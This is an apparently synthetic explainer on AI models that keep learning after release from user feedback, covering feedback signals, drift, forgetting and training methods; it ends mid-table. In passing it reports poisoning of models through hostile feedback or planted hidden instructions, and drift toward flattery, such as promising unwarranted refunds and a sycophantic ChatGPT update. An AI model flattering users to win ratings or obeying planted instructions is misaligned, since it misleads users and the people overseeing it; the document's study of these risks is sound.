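# Human grounding in continual learning: using people's feedback to guide AI models that keep learning after release

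## What it means for a released model to keep learning, and why people are needed in the loop

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that deals with systems that keep learning from new experience. Older research mostly used small neural networks that learned one task after another. Lately the phrase has been used for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and for the narrower question of whether a model can keep improving after release by learning from the work it does for its users. Human grounding means using those users' reactions, corrections and judgments to decide what such a model learns and to keep it from changing in ways nobody wanted.

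### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Developers set the weights in stages. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, gives the current order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (which now overlaps with a stage called mid-training), and reinforcement learning. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts web text well, one word or part of a word at a time. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of worked examples, so that the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring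 kinds more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's judgments. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in March 2022. People wrote demonstrations for the fine-tuning stage, then compared the model's answers and marked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those preferences, and the language model was then trained to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. Human judgment therefore already shapes ordinary models, but only before release, and it mostly comes from people the developer has recruited for the purpose.

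Developers normally stop training a model before they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. Developers may collect such reactions and train a later version on them, but they do this in separate phases and test the new version before releasing it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats this separation between training and use as the key property of normal practice.

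A model can use what someone tells it within a conversation because the words stay in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The next conversation starts without them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts extra computation on a question as continual learning only if it leaves a lasting change that affects later behaviour, even though the computation may improve the immediate answer a good deal.

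A released model can keep what it learns in its weights, through further training, or in written memory, which is text that the system stores and rereads later, such as notes about a user or a file of rules. Hou and colleagues compare the two. Weights take the most work to change and give the steadiest recall. Stored text is easy to write and easy for a person to read, but space is limited and the system has to find the right note at the right moment. Readability matters a lot for human oversight because anyone can open a note and delete it, while nobody can do that with a change spread across billions of weights.

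How much notes can convey is an open question. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), thinks they will never convey skill. He imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each reads the previous student's notes and then tries to play, but no text, however good, makes the next student proficient on the first attempt. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* is more optimistic, and leaves open the possibility that notes, retrieval and some retraining of the weights on the notes' contents could together be enough.

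### The loop

We treat version t of the model as a policy πₜ, a rule that gives the probability πₜ(y | x) of each response y in each context x. One turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. Version t receives a context x and produces a response y.
2. The person says or does something next, o.
3. A judge accepts or rejects the interaction (x, y, o). An accepted interaction is a lesson.
4. An update changes the system on the strength of the lessons, and the result is version t+1, with policy πₜ₊₁.

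The last step is (θₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, mₜ, Lₜ), where θₜ is the weights, mₜ is the written memory, Lₜ is the lessons from version t, and U is whatever procedure makes the update. A system that only takes notes updates m but not θ.

For example, a passenger asks a railway company's help assistant whether a missed connection entitles her to a refund (x). The assistant replies that it does (y), and she presses the thumbs-up button (o). The judge might be a rule that accepts every thumbs-up, or a clerk who looks up the booking and finds that she had no right to a refund. Under the rule, the model learns from the exchange, and version t+1 is slightly more likely to promise refunds than version t was.

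Version t+1 then produces the responses that passengers react to next. This is the main difference from training on a fixed dataset. If an update makes the assistant stop mentioning some option, passengers can't praise or complain about its advice on that option, so the feedback that might have corrected the update is never collected.

### What people do in it

"Human grounding" has no settled definition. Here it means tying what a model learns to evidence from people, and it covers three jobs that are easy to confuse. The passengers supply the learning signal when they rate a reply, correct it, or give up and telephone. The clerk checks the signal by finding out whether the reply that pleased the passenger was right. Somebody at the company has to approve the change, which means comparing version t+1 with version t before passengers use it and restoring the old version if the new one turns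 out worse. One person can do all of this in a small firm. A thumbs-up button that feeds straight into training collects the passengers' signal but leaves out the checking and approval.

Human grounding is related to two other terms. In the study of conversation, common ground is what two speakers both know and know they share. Symbol grounding is the problem of how words come to mean things in the world.

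People are needed in the loop, even though a program can often do the scoring, partly because much of what a model needs to learn only shows up in use. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel lists what goes on inside the organisations that use a model, what they use it for, and which mistakes it tends to make there. Simulation can reproduce only some of this. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training a coding model at the software company Cursor, where they found the user much harder to simulate than the user's computer.

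A learning loop can run without people. Hou and colleagues describe a method, TTRL, in which the model samples answers to a question and a majority vote among them determines its reward. This may well improve a model that is usually right, but if the model usually makes the same mistake, the majority will be wrong too, and nothing inside the loop can reveal the error.

But people's reactions alone aren't enough either. Transformer concluded that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily make a model racist, while well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training, given enough updates. Patel adds that someone could plant a hidden instruction in a model that pools lessons from all its users. These risks are reasons for the second and third jobs, checking and approval, rather than reasons to avoid learning from people altogether.

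### Adaptation, drift and forgetting

Adaptation is a change that makes the model serve people better, by standards they would endorse if they knew the facts and had thought about them. For example, after a railway renames its off-peak tickets, passengers keep correcting an AI assistant that uses the old names, and within a week it uses the new ones.

Drift is a lasting change in behaviour that nobody intended and that conflicts with those standards. For example, the assistant becomes a little readier each week to promise refunds because passengers like to hear it. Its ratings rise, just as they do with the new ticket names. Telling the two cases apart requires the company's refund policy, which the ratings don't contain.

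Forgetting is the loss of earlier skills or safeguards when a network trains on something new. After a month of training on refund questions, the assistant's Welsh may get worse, or it may stop asking for a booking reference before discussing somebody's journey. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters began with light fine-tuning of existing models, and that these models got better at the target tasks but worse at other things.

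It is less clear how serious forgetting is for the largest models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining have greatly reduced it. Its evidence is strong: developers already train each model in several very different stages, which would fail if each stage wiped out the last. But Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which larger models forgot more, though these models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters (weights), which is small by present standards. They also cite work in which training on a sequence of new tasks weakened instruction-following and safety behaviour as well as general ability. Some of the measured loss seems to be recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the old task.

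### Methods built for a model that stays the same

Much of what developers do to make a model safe assumes that the model won't change. Stephanie Chan examines the consequences in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, which she gave as a keynote at the CoLLAS conference in 2025 and again at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. The abstract attributes the difficulty to techniques that assume "a single static base model".

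Her first case is the model card, a document that developers publish with a new model. It reports how the model did on fixed benchmarks and in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Once the model changes after release, the card describes a version that people no longer use, and there is no reason to assume that the results carry over. Repeating all the tests after every update would cost too much.

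The other case is alignment training, which uses reinforcement learning to give a model the behaviour its developer wants. Chan calls it massive and expensive, and says that developers cannot do it repeatedly. Large reinforcement learning runs are indeed expensive, and Lambert puts them at more than 10,000 processors for weeks at a time. But Chan's claim is too strong as a general statement about reinforcement learning. Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for obvious regressions. Five hours is enough time for some retraining and testing, but not for the whole course of alignment training or the whole model card.

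Chan points out that the scale of the problem depends on how many models there are and how often they change. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which makes 720,000 new versions a day.

She also offers evidence that safeguards can easily be lost. Researchers found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safety training, and one developer turned the assistant model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a raw base model by training it on a small collection of web text. Neither case involved learning from users after release, and the developer in the second meant to undo the assistant training. The first bears more directly on continual learning because it shows that the damage can happen without anyone intending it.

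If developers test more often by running the same tests on every version, and the results become part of what the model learns from, the model may come to fit the tests. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, made a related point at Davos in early 2026, Transformer reported. Machine learning students are taught early that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", she said, and a model that learns in use mixes the two.

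Chan thinks some methods might still work for models that keep learning. Classifiers can monitor a model's behaviour while people use it. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between answers, so it doesn't need a fixed list of correct ones. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even when those laws change. But by her account, nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning, and she expects that they won't be enough on their own.

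Patel argues that rules focused on the moment between training and release won't work well for models that keep learning, and that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense. At its fastest pace, Cursor would produce more than 400 versions in a quarter, so an inspector who examined only the current one would learn little about the rest. The inspection would have to cover how the company makes and approves its updates.

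### Learning after release in late 2026

Some released models do keep learning, despite statements from early 2026 that they do not. Written memory is now common, and most chat platforms keep some notes on their users. Fewer models have weights that change with use, but some commercial products include them. Cursor first did this with Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves some form of learning after release, including some whose systems only revise their notes or instructions.

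These weight-changing products learn only narrow things. Patel noted in June 2026 that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day but learns only which edits people accept. He knew of no released model that updated its weights differently for different users. Training needs far more examples than one person's work supplies. Serving separate weights to each user is also expensive, because the hardware runs efficiently only when thousands of requests share the same weights. Patel roughly estimated that serving one person a private set of weights could be a hundred times less computationally efficient, though a large company with enough traffic would avoid this problem.

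The problem was still unsolved for general-purpose models in the autumn. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. But in September, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, still named a failure to solve continual learning as one reason AI might not have transformed the world by 2036, in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Some researchers think the problem is overrated. Lambert has argued that simply scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from how humans learn.

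Patel guesses that by the end of 2027, an assistant will work beside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training would move what the assistant learned that week into the model's weights. The person would therefore decide with a single rating whether the model keeps a whole week of learning.

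## The signals people give, and what each one can tell a model

Patel imagines a person giving a single thumbs-up for a week of an assistant's work. This takes almost no effort and provides one bit of information. The week may have included forty good decisions and two bad ones, and the one rating covers them all. Other signals give much more information about what the model did well or badly, but they take more effort, and fewer people give them.

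### Ratings and thumbs

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with AI features in a joint project with the online marketplace eBay. Eight had no feedback tool. The other 32 mostly used thumbs ratings, and they asked for complaints much more often than for praise.

The team then watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Participants readily chose a thumb to mark an unhelpful answer, but they disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed only one generated item, some thought the thumb applied to that item and others to the whole feature. When the problem was more serious, such as potentially harmful output, some passed over the thumbs and looked for a way to report it, because they assumed that the thumbs only counted votes. Thirteen people, all between 36 and 70, are too few to show how common this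 is, but their responses suggest that a count of thumbs-down may miss the most serious complaints.

After a user gives a thumbs rating, many products show a list of possible complaints. The lists always covered things like accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. A finer scale didn't help much either; one participant said that five stars had "too many shades of gray".

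Positive reactions can push a model toward a positive tone or flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate, and love reactions were also associated with users staying longer. But the reward model mainly captured positive tone, so the developers paired it with separate checks on facts and safety. OpenAI named thumbs data as one contributor to an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

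A rating also comes early. The passenger who likes the railway assistant's answer about her refund hasn't applied for the refund yet.

### Comparisons

On Chatbot Arena, a public site for testing language models, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. This costs more than a thumb because the person has to read both answers. The standard mathematical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets

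P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both leaves it unchanged, so a comparison can't show whether either answer was good enough to use. If both of the assistant's answers wrongly promise a refund, one curtly and one kindly, the passenger will pick the kind one.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on absolute labels, from 1 (the user rejected the answer) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied). On 948 held-out replies, it was better than reward models trained on comparisons at separating the replies users had liked from the ones they had disliked. It did better partly because the test labels came from the same procedure as its training labels.

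### Corrections and rephrased requests

People also react in the conversation itself, without anyone asking them to. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such reactions into five kinds and counted them by hand in 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats. They found 101 cases:

- 37 times, the person repeated or rephrased the request.
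- 24 times, the person asked for something missing from the answer.
- 18 times, the person pointed out an error and gave information about how to fix it.
- 13 times, the person only said that the answer was wrong.
- 9 times, the person praised or thanked the model.

A correction that includes the fix is the most useful of these signals, and it takes only a sentence or two. But many corrections reflect one person's wishes, so they can mislead a model. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that is worth remembering for that person, but making every pasta recipe vegan would be a mistake. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had a model judge which real complaints should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. It accepted 47.9% of them, and a human checker agreed with 86% of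 its verdicts.

Some complaints are unjustified. Users often object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels of this kind in a dataset of 186,000. The corrections raised their smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on cases where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on cases where answering was right.

A rephrased request is harder to interpret than an explicit correction. The model may have misunderstood a clear question, or the person may have realised that the first version was unclear. In the second case, little is wrong with the answer, but the model could still learn to ask what the person meant.

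### Edits, demonstrations and takeovers

If the railway's assistant drafts letters and a clerk corrects them before posting, the edits take no extra work, because the clerk has to get the letters right anyway. They show exactly which words were wrong and what should replace them, but not why. The clerk may have fixed a false statement about the refund rules, or may just dislike the word "kindly". An unedited sentence is even weaker evidence, because a busy clerk may not have read it.

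In a demonstration, the person shows the model how to do something. Demonstrations take the most effort of all these signals, and people give them in very different ways. In *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues had 40 students teach a robot the names of household objects over five sessions each. The students put objects in front of the robot, named them on a tablet, and tested whether it could find them.

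None of the 25 objects got the same name from every student. The apple got three different names and the red cup fourteen, and one student named the stapler "The Better Robot". Ten students gave the same name to at least two different objects, and several used "cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug.

The robot's behaviour changed the teaching as well. Half the students had a robot that forgot earlier objects whenever it learned new ones. By the fifth session, students in this group who had programmed robots before were showing it about 11 images per object, while the rest showed about 3. Experienced teachers got no better accuracy than beginners, despite the extra images. All the teachers were students aged 18 to 37, so teaching probably varies more among the general public.

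A takeover is a demonstration that starts in the middle of the model's work. A programmer stops a coding agent and writes the function herself, or a driver grabs the wheel. The takeover shows when the person stopped trusting the model and what they did instead. But nobody finds out what would have happened if the model had continued. The programmer may have stepped in because the agent was about to break something, or because she could type the last four lines faster.

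### Silence and leaving

People usually don't comment on a model's answer. Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. They found that 82% of the messages expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Of the neutral messages they read themselves, 86% were new requests.

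Users may move on even when an answer is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users had given feedback only 11 times in 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot dataset, although earlier annotators had marked 48 errors in them. Some people also respond politely when a model fails.

Peng and colleagues counted a user's neutral reaction to a reply as positive if the user praised another reply on the same topic within two turns. This added about 12,000 examples. The assumption that these neutral reactions signal approval seems reasonable, but the researchers checked only 20 cases, and it held in 18 of them.

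The end of a conversation is even harder to interpret, because people leave both when the answer is perfect and when it is hopeless. About two thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M had no follow-up message. Whether people come back next month is better evidence of satisfaction, but by then it reflects hundreds of answers at once.

### Finding feedback in ordinary conversation

A million chats are too many for people to read, so researchers use another language model to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave theirs a whole conversation and definitions of the five kinds of feedback. The model had to quote any words that contained feedback and name the kind. A short program then discarded every result whose quotation didn't appear in the user's messages or whose kind wasn't one of the five.

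The method flagged 134 cases in the hand-labelled conversations, and 58 were correct. Its precision (the share of flagged cases that were correct) was 0.43, and its recall (the share of real cases that it flagged) was 0.58. When the researchers removed the definitions and asked only for signs of satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help, because it gave the top score more than 96% of the time.

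They then ran the full method on LMSYS-Chat-1M and got 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise.

How common feedback is depends heavily on the definition. Several groups have counted it in WildChat, with very different results:

- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations.
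- Peng and colleagues found them in 18% of follow-up messages.
- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classed 26.5% of all user messages as further attempts with feedback, which is about 36% of follow-ups.
- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 first follow-ups.

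The gap comes mostly from messages such as a request to label the y-axis of a chart. Liu and colleagues count this as a sign that the first chart was unsatisfactory, but it could just as well be the next step in a job that is going fine. Any system that learns from conversations has to classify such messages one way or the other, and that choice determines whether it learns from a few complaints or many.

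### What training on this feedback has gained

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals 69% to 81.5% of the time, but the originals had never been trained as chat assistants. GPT-4 preferred the largest model to its original 78% of the time after training on the praised replies, and 75% of the time after training on random chats instead. Most of the gain therefore came from training on chats of any kind.

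Shi and colleagues used complaints to build 20,281 training examples, each with a better and a worse reply. Training on these examples raised the score of a small model, Phi 3, from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests. A control without user feedback did nearly as well, at 30.5%. The advantage of feedback was clearer for Qwen 2 when it wrote its own training replies, with a score of 36.1% against the control's 29.2%.

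Peng and colleagues' result is stronger because they started with a model that had already been through extensive preference training. Training it further with a reward model built from users' reactions raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results from using complaints to improve models. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Using the complaints helped one model, Vicuna, on short, simple questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, using the complaints did worse than rewriting from scratch in every case. Mistral, the other model, scored 31.8 on WildBench with the complaints and 51.7 without them.

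Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that flawed scoring hides how useful the feedback is. They planted errors in 2,000 answers and had models revise them. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a large model fixed 95.6% and 86.3%. Real complaints gave similar gains. Yet a judge model that saw only the question and the two revisions often preferred the one written without feedback. In cases from real chats where the large model fixed the answer only when it had the feedback, the judge chose the fixed answer 34% of the time.

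A judge who hasn't seen the complaint will undervalue the repair. In the earlier experiment, which supports this, rewrites based on complaints beat rewrites from scratch 19% of the time when the scorer couldn't see the complaint and 48% when it could, though even the higher figure is no better than a tie. The evidence from real chats is also weaker than the evidence from planted errors, because human checkers and the automatic judge agreed only slightly on whether a real complaint had been resolved. Feedback clearly helps a model repair the answer that drew the feedback, but it is less certain how much the repair teaches the model about other people's questions.

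### Which action was at fault

Suppose an assistant takes twelve actions to book a train. It misreads the date in the second, pays in the ninth, and sends a confirmation in the twelfth. The passenger discovers the mistake the next morning and types "useless". This is an example of the credit problem, because the complaint is justified but doesn't identify which action caused the mistake.

The simplest rule is to blame the last action, which would teach the assistant not to send polite confirmations. Methods that extract feedback from chats mostly work this way. Liu and colleagues treat each complaint as being about the latest reply, but acknowledge that a user may mean an earlier one. Another rule is to spread the blame evenly over all twelve actions, which penalizes many sensible steps along with the bad one. Over thousands of bookings, misread dates would turn up more often in failures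 than in successes, and the sensible steps would not, but one person makes far too few complaints for that pattern to show.

The fault may also lie outside the model's weights. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) divide an AI agent into the model and its harness (the memory, tools and workflows around it). They note that a failure can start in either part or in how the two interact. If the wrong date came from an old note in the assistant's memory, retraining the weights would not remove the note.

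Models can learn much more easily from more specific feedback. Jin and colleagues simulated users who read a wrong solution to a maths problem and said only where the error was, for example that step 3 seemed to contain one. Training on the revised solutions raised a model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the locations of the errors came from human annotators who had already checked every step. Few real users would do that work, and when an assistant makes a booking, they can't check its steps unless it shows them.

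### Who is missing

Feedback overstates dissatisfaction when unhappy people are more likely to give it. Suppose 900 passengers are happy with the assistant and 100 are not. If 1% of the happy passengers praise it and 30% of the unhappy ones complain, the company receives 9 pieces of praise and 30 complaints. Complaints then make up 77% of the feedback, although only 10% of passengers are dissatisfied. Shi and colleagues warn of this bias in their own data, where 13,582 conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5,447 contained satisfaction.

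Some people don't know that they can give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Among those who explained why they had never submitted feedback, about a third were unaware of the option and about a quarter lacked the time or interest. Frik and colleagues found products that accepted feedback on their websites but not in their mobile versions. Researchers narrow the group further by language. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out non-English chats when they labelled and tested, and Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese.

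Praise sometimes comes from users a developer wouldn't choose to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from users who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and encouraged it when it complied.

It matters who gives feedback, because people want different things. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 49.9% wanted long, informative answers while 36.0% wanted short ones. If the first group comments more, the model's answers will get longer for everybody. A test built around typical preferences won't show that this is worse for people who want short answers, and Shi and colleagues deliberately built their test to represent the majority.

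Collecting feedback from more people helps. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and got better reward models when the examples came from ten times as many users. But the feedback still comes only from users. The ticket-office staff who have to refuse passengers the refunds the assistant wrongly promised may never use the assistant, and so never get to rate it.

### The signals compared

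The last column of the table is about what the person knows when giving the signal.

| Signal | How often it comes | How clear it is | Could the person see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or thumb | Seldom; products ask mainly for complaints | Low: good or bad, often of uncertain scope | The answer, but usually not its consequences |
| Comparison | Only when a product asks | Clear about which is better, not about whether either is good | Both answers, but not what follows from them |
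| Written correction | 31 of 101 feedback cases in LMSYS chats | High if it includes the fix, though it may be personal taste | The answer, and the error they noticed |
| Rephrased request | 37 of 101 cases in the same chats | Medium: the question may have been at fault | The answer only |
| Edit | Regular where people use the model's drafts | High about what to change, low about why | The finished draft, sometimes its later use |
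| Demonstration | Rare, since it takes deliberate teaching | High, but varies from one teacher to another | Yes, if they can test the model afterwards |
| Takeover | Depends on the task | Clear about when, less so about why | Their own result, never the one the model would have reached |
| Silence or leaving | Most of the time | Very low | Often unknown |

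## Turning interactions into changes in the model's weights

A person who reads a complaint such as "I said yes or no only" can work out that the answer was wrong, what was wrong with it and roughly what would have been right. A training method can use all of that information or reduce it to a negative score. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from the full wording down to a single number. Methods that learn from a model's own users began with feedback buttons, near the single-number end of that range, and have since come to keep more of the feedback.

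### Yes and no as rewards

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2023) trained an agent to play a game in which two players move around a three-dimensional scene and collect matching cards. A person leads and types instructions, which the agent follows by moving forward or backward, turning left or right, or stopping. At any time while the agent moves, the leader can press a button for "good" or "bad".

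The presses first have to be matched to actions. Suhr and Artzi allowed 0.2 seconds for human reaction time, added up the presses (+1 or −1) that fell between one action and the next, and used the sign of the total as the reward. This gave 63.1% of actions a reward. A leader may wait a few steps before deciding that the agent has gone the wrong way, so they usually assigned an action with no reward the next reward given within eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%, and about 7% of the rewards were wrong.

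They treated the training as a contextual bandit problem. The learner sees a situation, picks one action and gets a reward for it at once, and nothing that happens later counts. For context x, action y and reward r, each example changes the weights in the direction

c · r · ∇ log π(y | x), where c = min(1, π_now(y | x) / π_then(y | x)).

A positive reward makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The factor c adjusts for examples collected from earlier versions of the model. If the version that took the action gave it a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.1, the example counts a fifth as much. Without c, repeatedly punishing an action that had already become rare would produce larger and larger changes.

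Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, with 46,573 instructions in total, the share that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this gain could have come from players getting better at the game. To check, Suhr and Artzi gave players either the first agent or the last without saying which. The first now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so roughly a fifth of the improvement came from people learning how to instruct the agent.

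The method also improved a weak initial agent, trained on about a quarter of the usual demonstrations, from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds. But players rated only 2% of its first-round games positively, and few companies could release a product that bad and wait for it to improve.

### Rereading past conversations

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) did not use feedback buttons in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. Their method, RESPECT, relies on approval being easier to recognise than a correct answer, since even someone who understands nothing about a task can tell that "not again" is a complaint.

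In another test of the method, a person and a model play a game with ten abstract shapes. The person describes three to five of them, usually over several messages, and the model tries to select exactly those shapes within 20 turns. After each round of games, a copy of the original model reviews every choice together with what the person said afterwards, and labels the choice positive or negative. The playing model then trains on the labelled choices, and neither model is given the correct answers.

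The share of games won rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. When the researchers brought back the initial model at the end, it won 33%, so almost none of the gain came from the players getting better. The labels were also fairly good. When the copy labelled a choice positive, the person had approved of it, or at least not objected, more than 90% of the time.

The best of six versions trained only on choices that received positive feedback. Suhr and Artzi's card-game agent, by contrast, did worse without negative feedback, at 76.8% against 81.0% in the fourth round. The number of options may explain the difference. Their agent has five actions, so ruling one out is informative. In the other task, ten shapes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so ruling out one combination narrows the choice very little.

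Each experiment trained a model to play only one game. Chen, Gul and colleagues expect that their model lost some general ability during training, which is partly why they had the original model do the labelling.

### Rewriting answers and using the user's history

A positive or negative label leaves out what the person wanted changed. Jin and colleagues' work at Meta, called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, keeps more of this information. Its two methods each produce pairs of answers in which one is better.

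In the first method, the model uses the person's follow-up to revise an unsatisfactory answer, and the revision is paired with the original as the better answer. The second method is for requests that drew no useful follow-up. The model summarises the user's preferences from their past conversations in a text called a persona, then writes 64 candidate answers to the request. A reward model given the persona scores the candidates, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. If someone regularly asks for statistics, answers with statistics score higher for that person.

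Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs. With persona p, better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻, it maximises

log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p) − log π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p) ] ).

Here σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how sharply the two answers are separated. The model improves its score by favouring y⁺ over y⁻ more than the frozen copy does.

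Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat conversations. Another model read each user's history and compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original replies. Before this training, Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training on rewrites raised this to 52.0%, and training with persona-based rewards raised it to 51.3%.

Much of the gain didn't depend on what the users had said, though. Rewriting answers from scratch, without the follow-up, reached 46.3%, and a reward model that ignored the persona reached 47.9%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single instructions with no user history, the persona added less than a point (77.9% versus 77.0%). The persona mattered most for personal fit, where persona-based rewards scored 61.0% and generic rewards scored 52.7%.

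The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues dropped every rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, and removed low-quality examples. Without these filters, the gain on the user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Choosing which rewrites to keep may therefore matter as much as producing them.

### Hindsight self-distillation

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole follow-up message and needs no reward model, rewrite or label. A model can usually improve its answer once it has seen the user's complaint, so the method trains it to give that kind of improved answer before the user complains.

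Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation both are the same model, but the teacher gets extra information. Here the extra information is the user's next message, o. The software puts it in the prompt with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer. The teacher doesn't write a new reply. The software only computes how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of the original reply is now. The advantage of token i is

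A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i),

where y_<i is the part of the reply before that token. A token that becomes more probable in hindsight has a positive advantage, and training reinforces it. A token that becomes less probable has a negative one, and training suppresses it.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects that they asked for only YES or NO. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

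| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the model could have stopped but didn't. "YES" is slightly encouraged because the user never disputed it. A thumbs-down on the whole reply would have penalized "YES" as much as the rest. The advantages add up to about −3.3, so the full reply is 27 times less probable in hindsight.

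The update moves the weights along the sum of A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x, y_<i) over the tokens. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, this is the same as reducing

Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i) ),

with the teacher held fixed during each step. KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, so the update pulls the model toward its own behaviour in hindsight.

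### What it gained on real conversations

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected for its user feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 interactions. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

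| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
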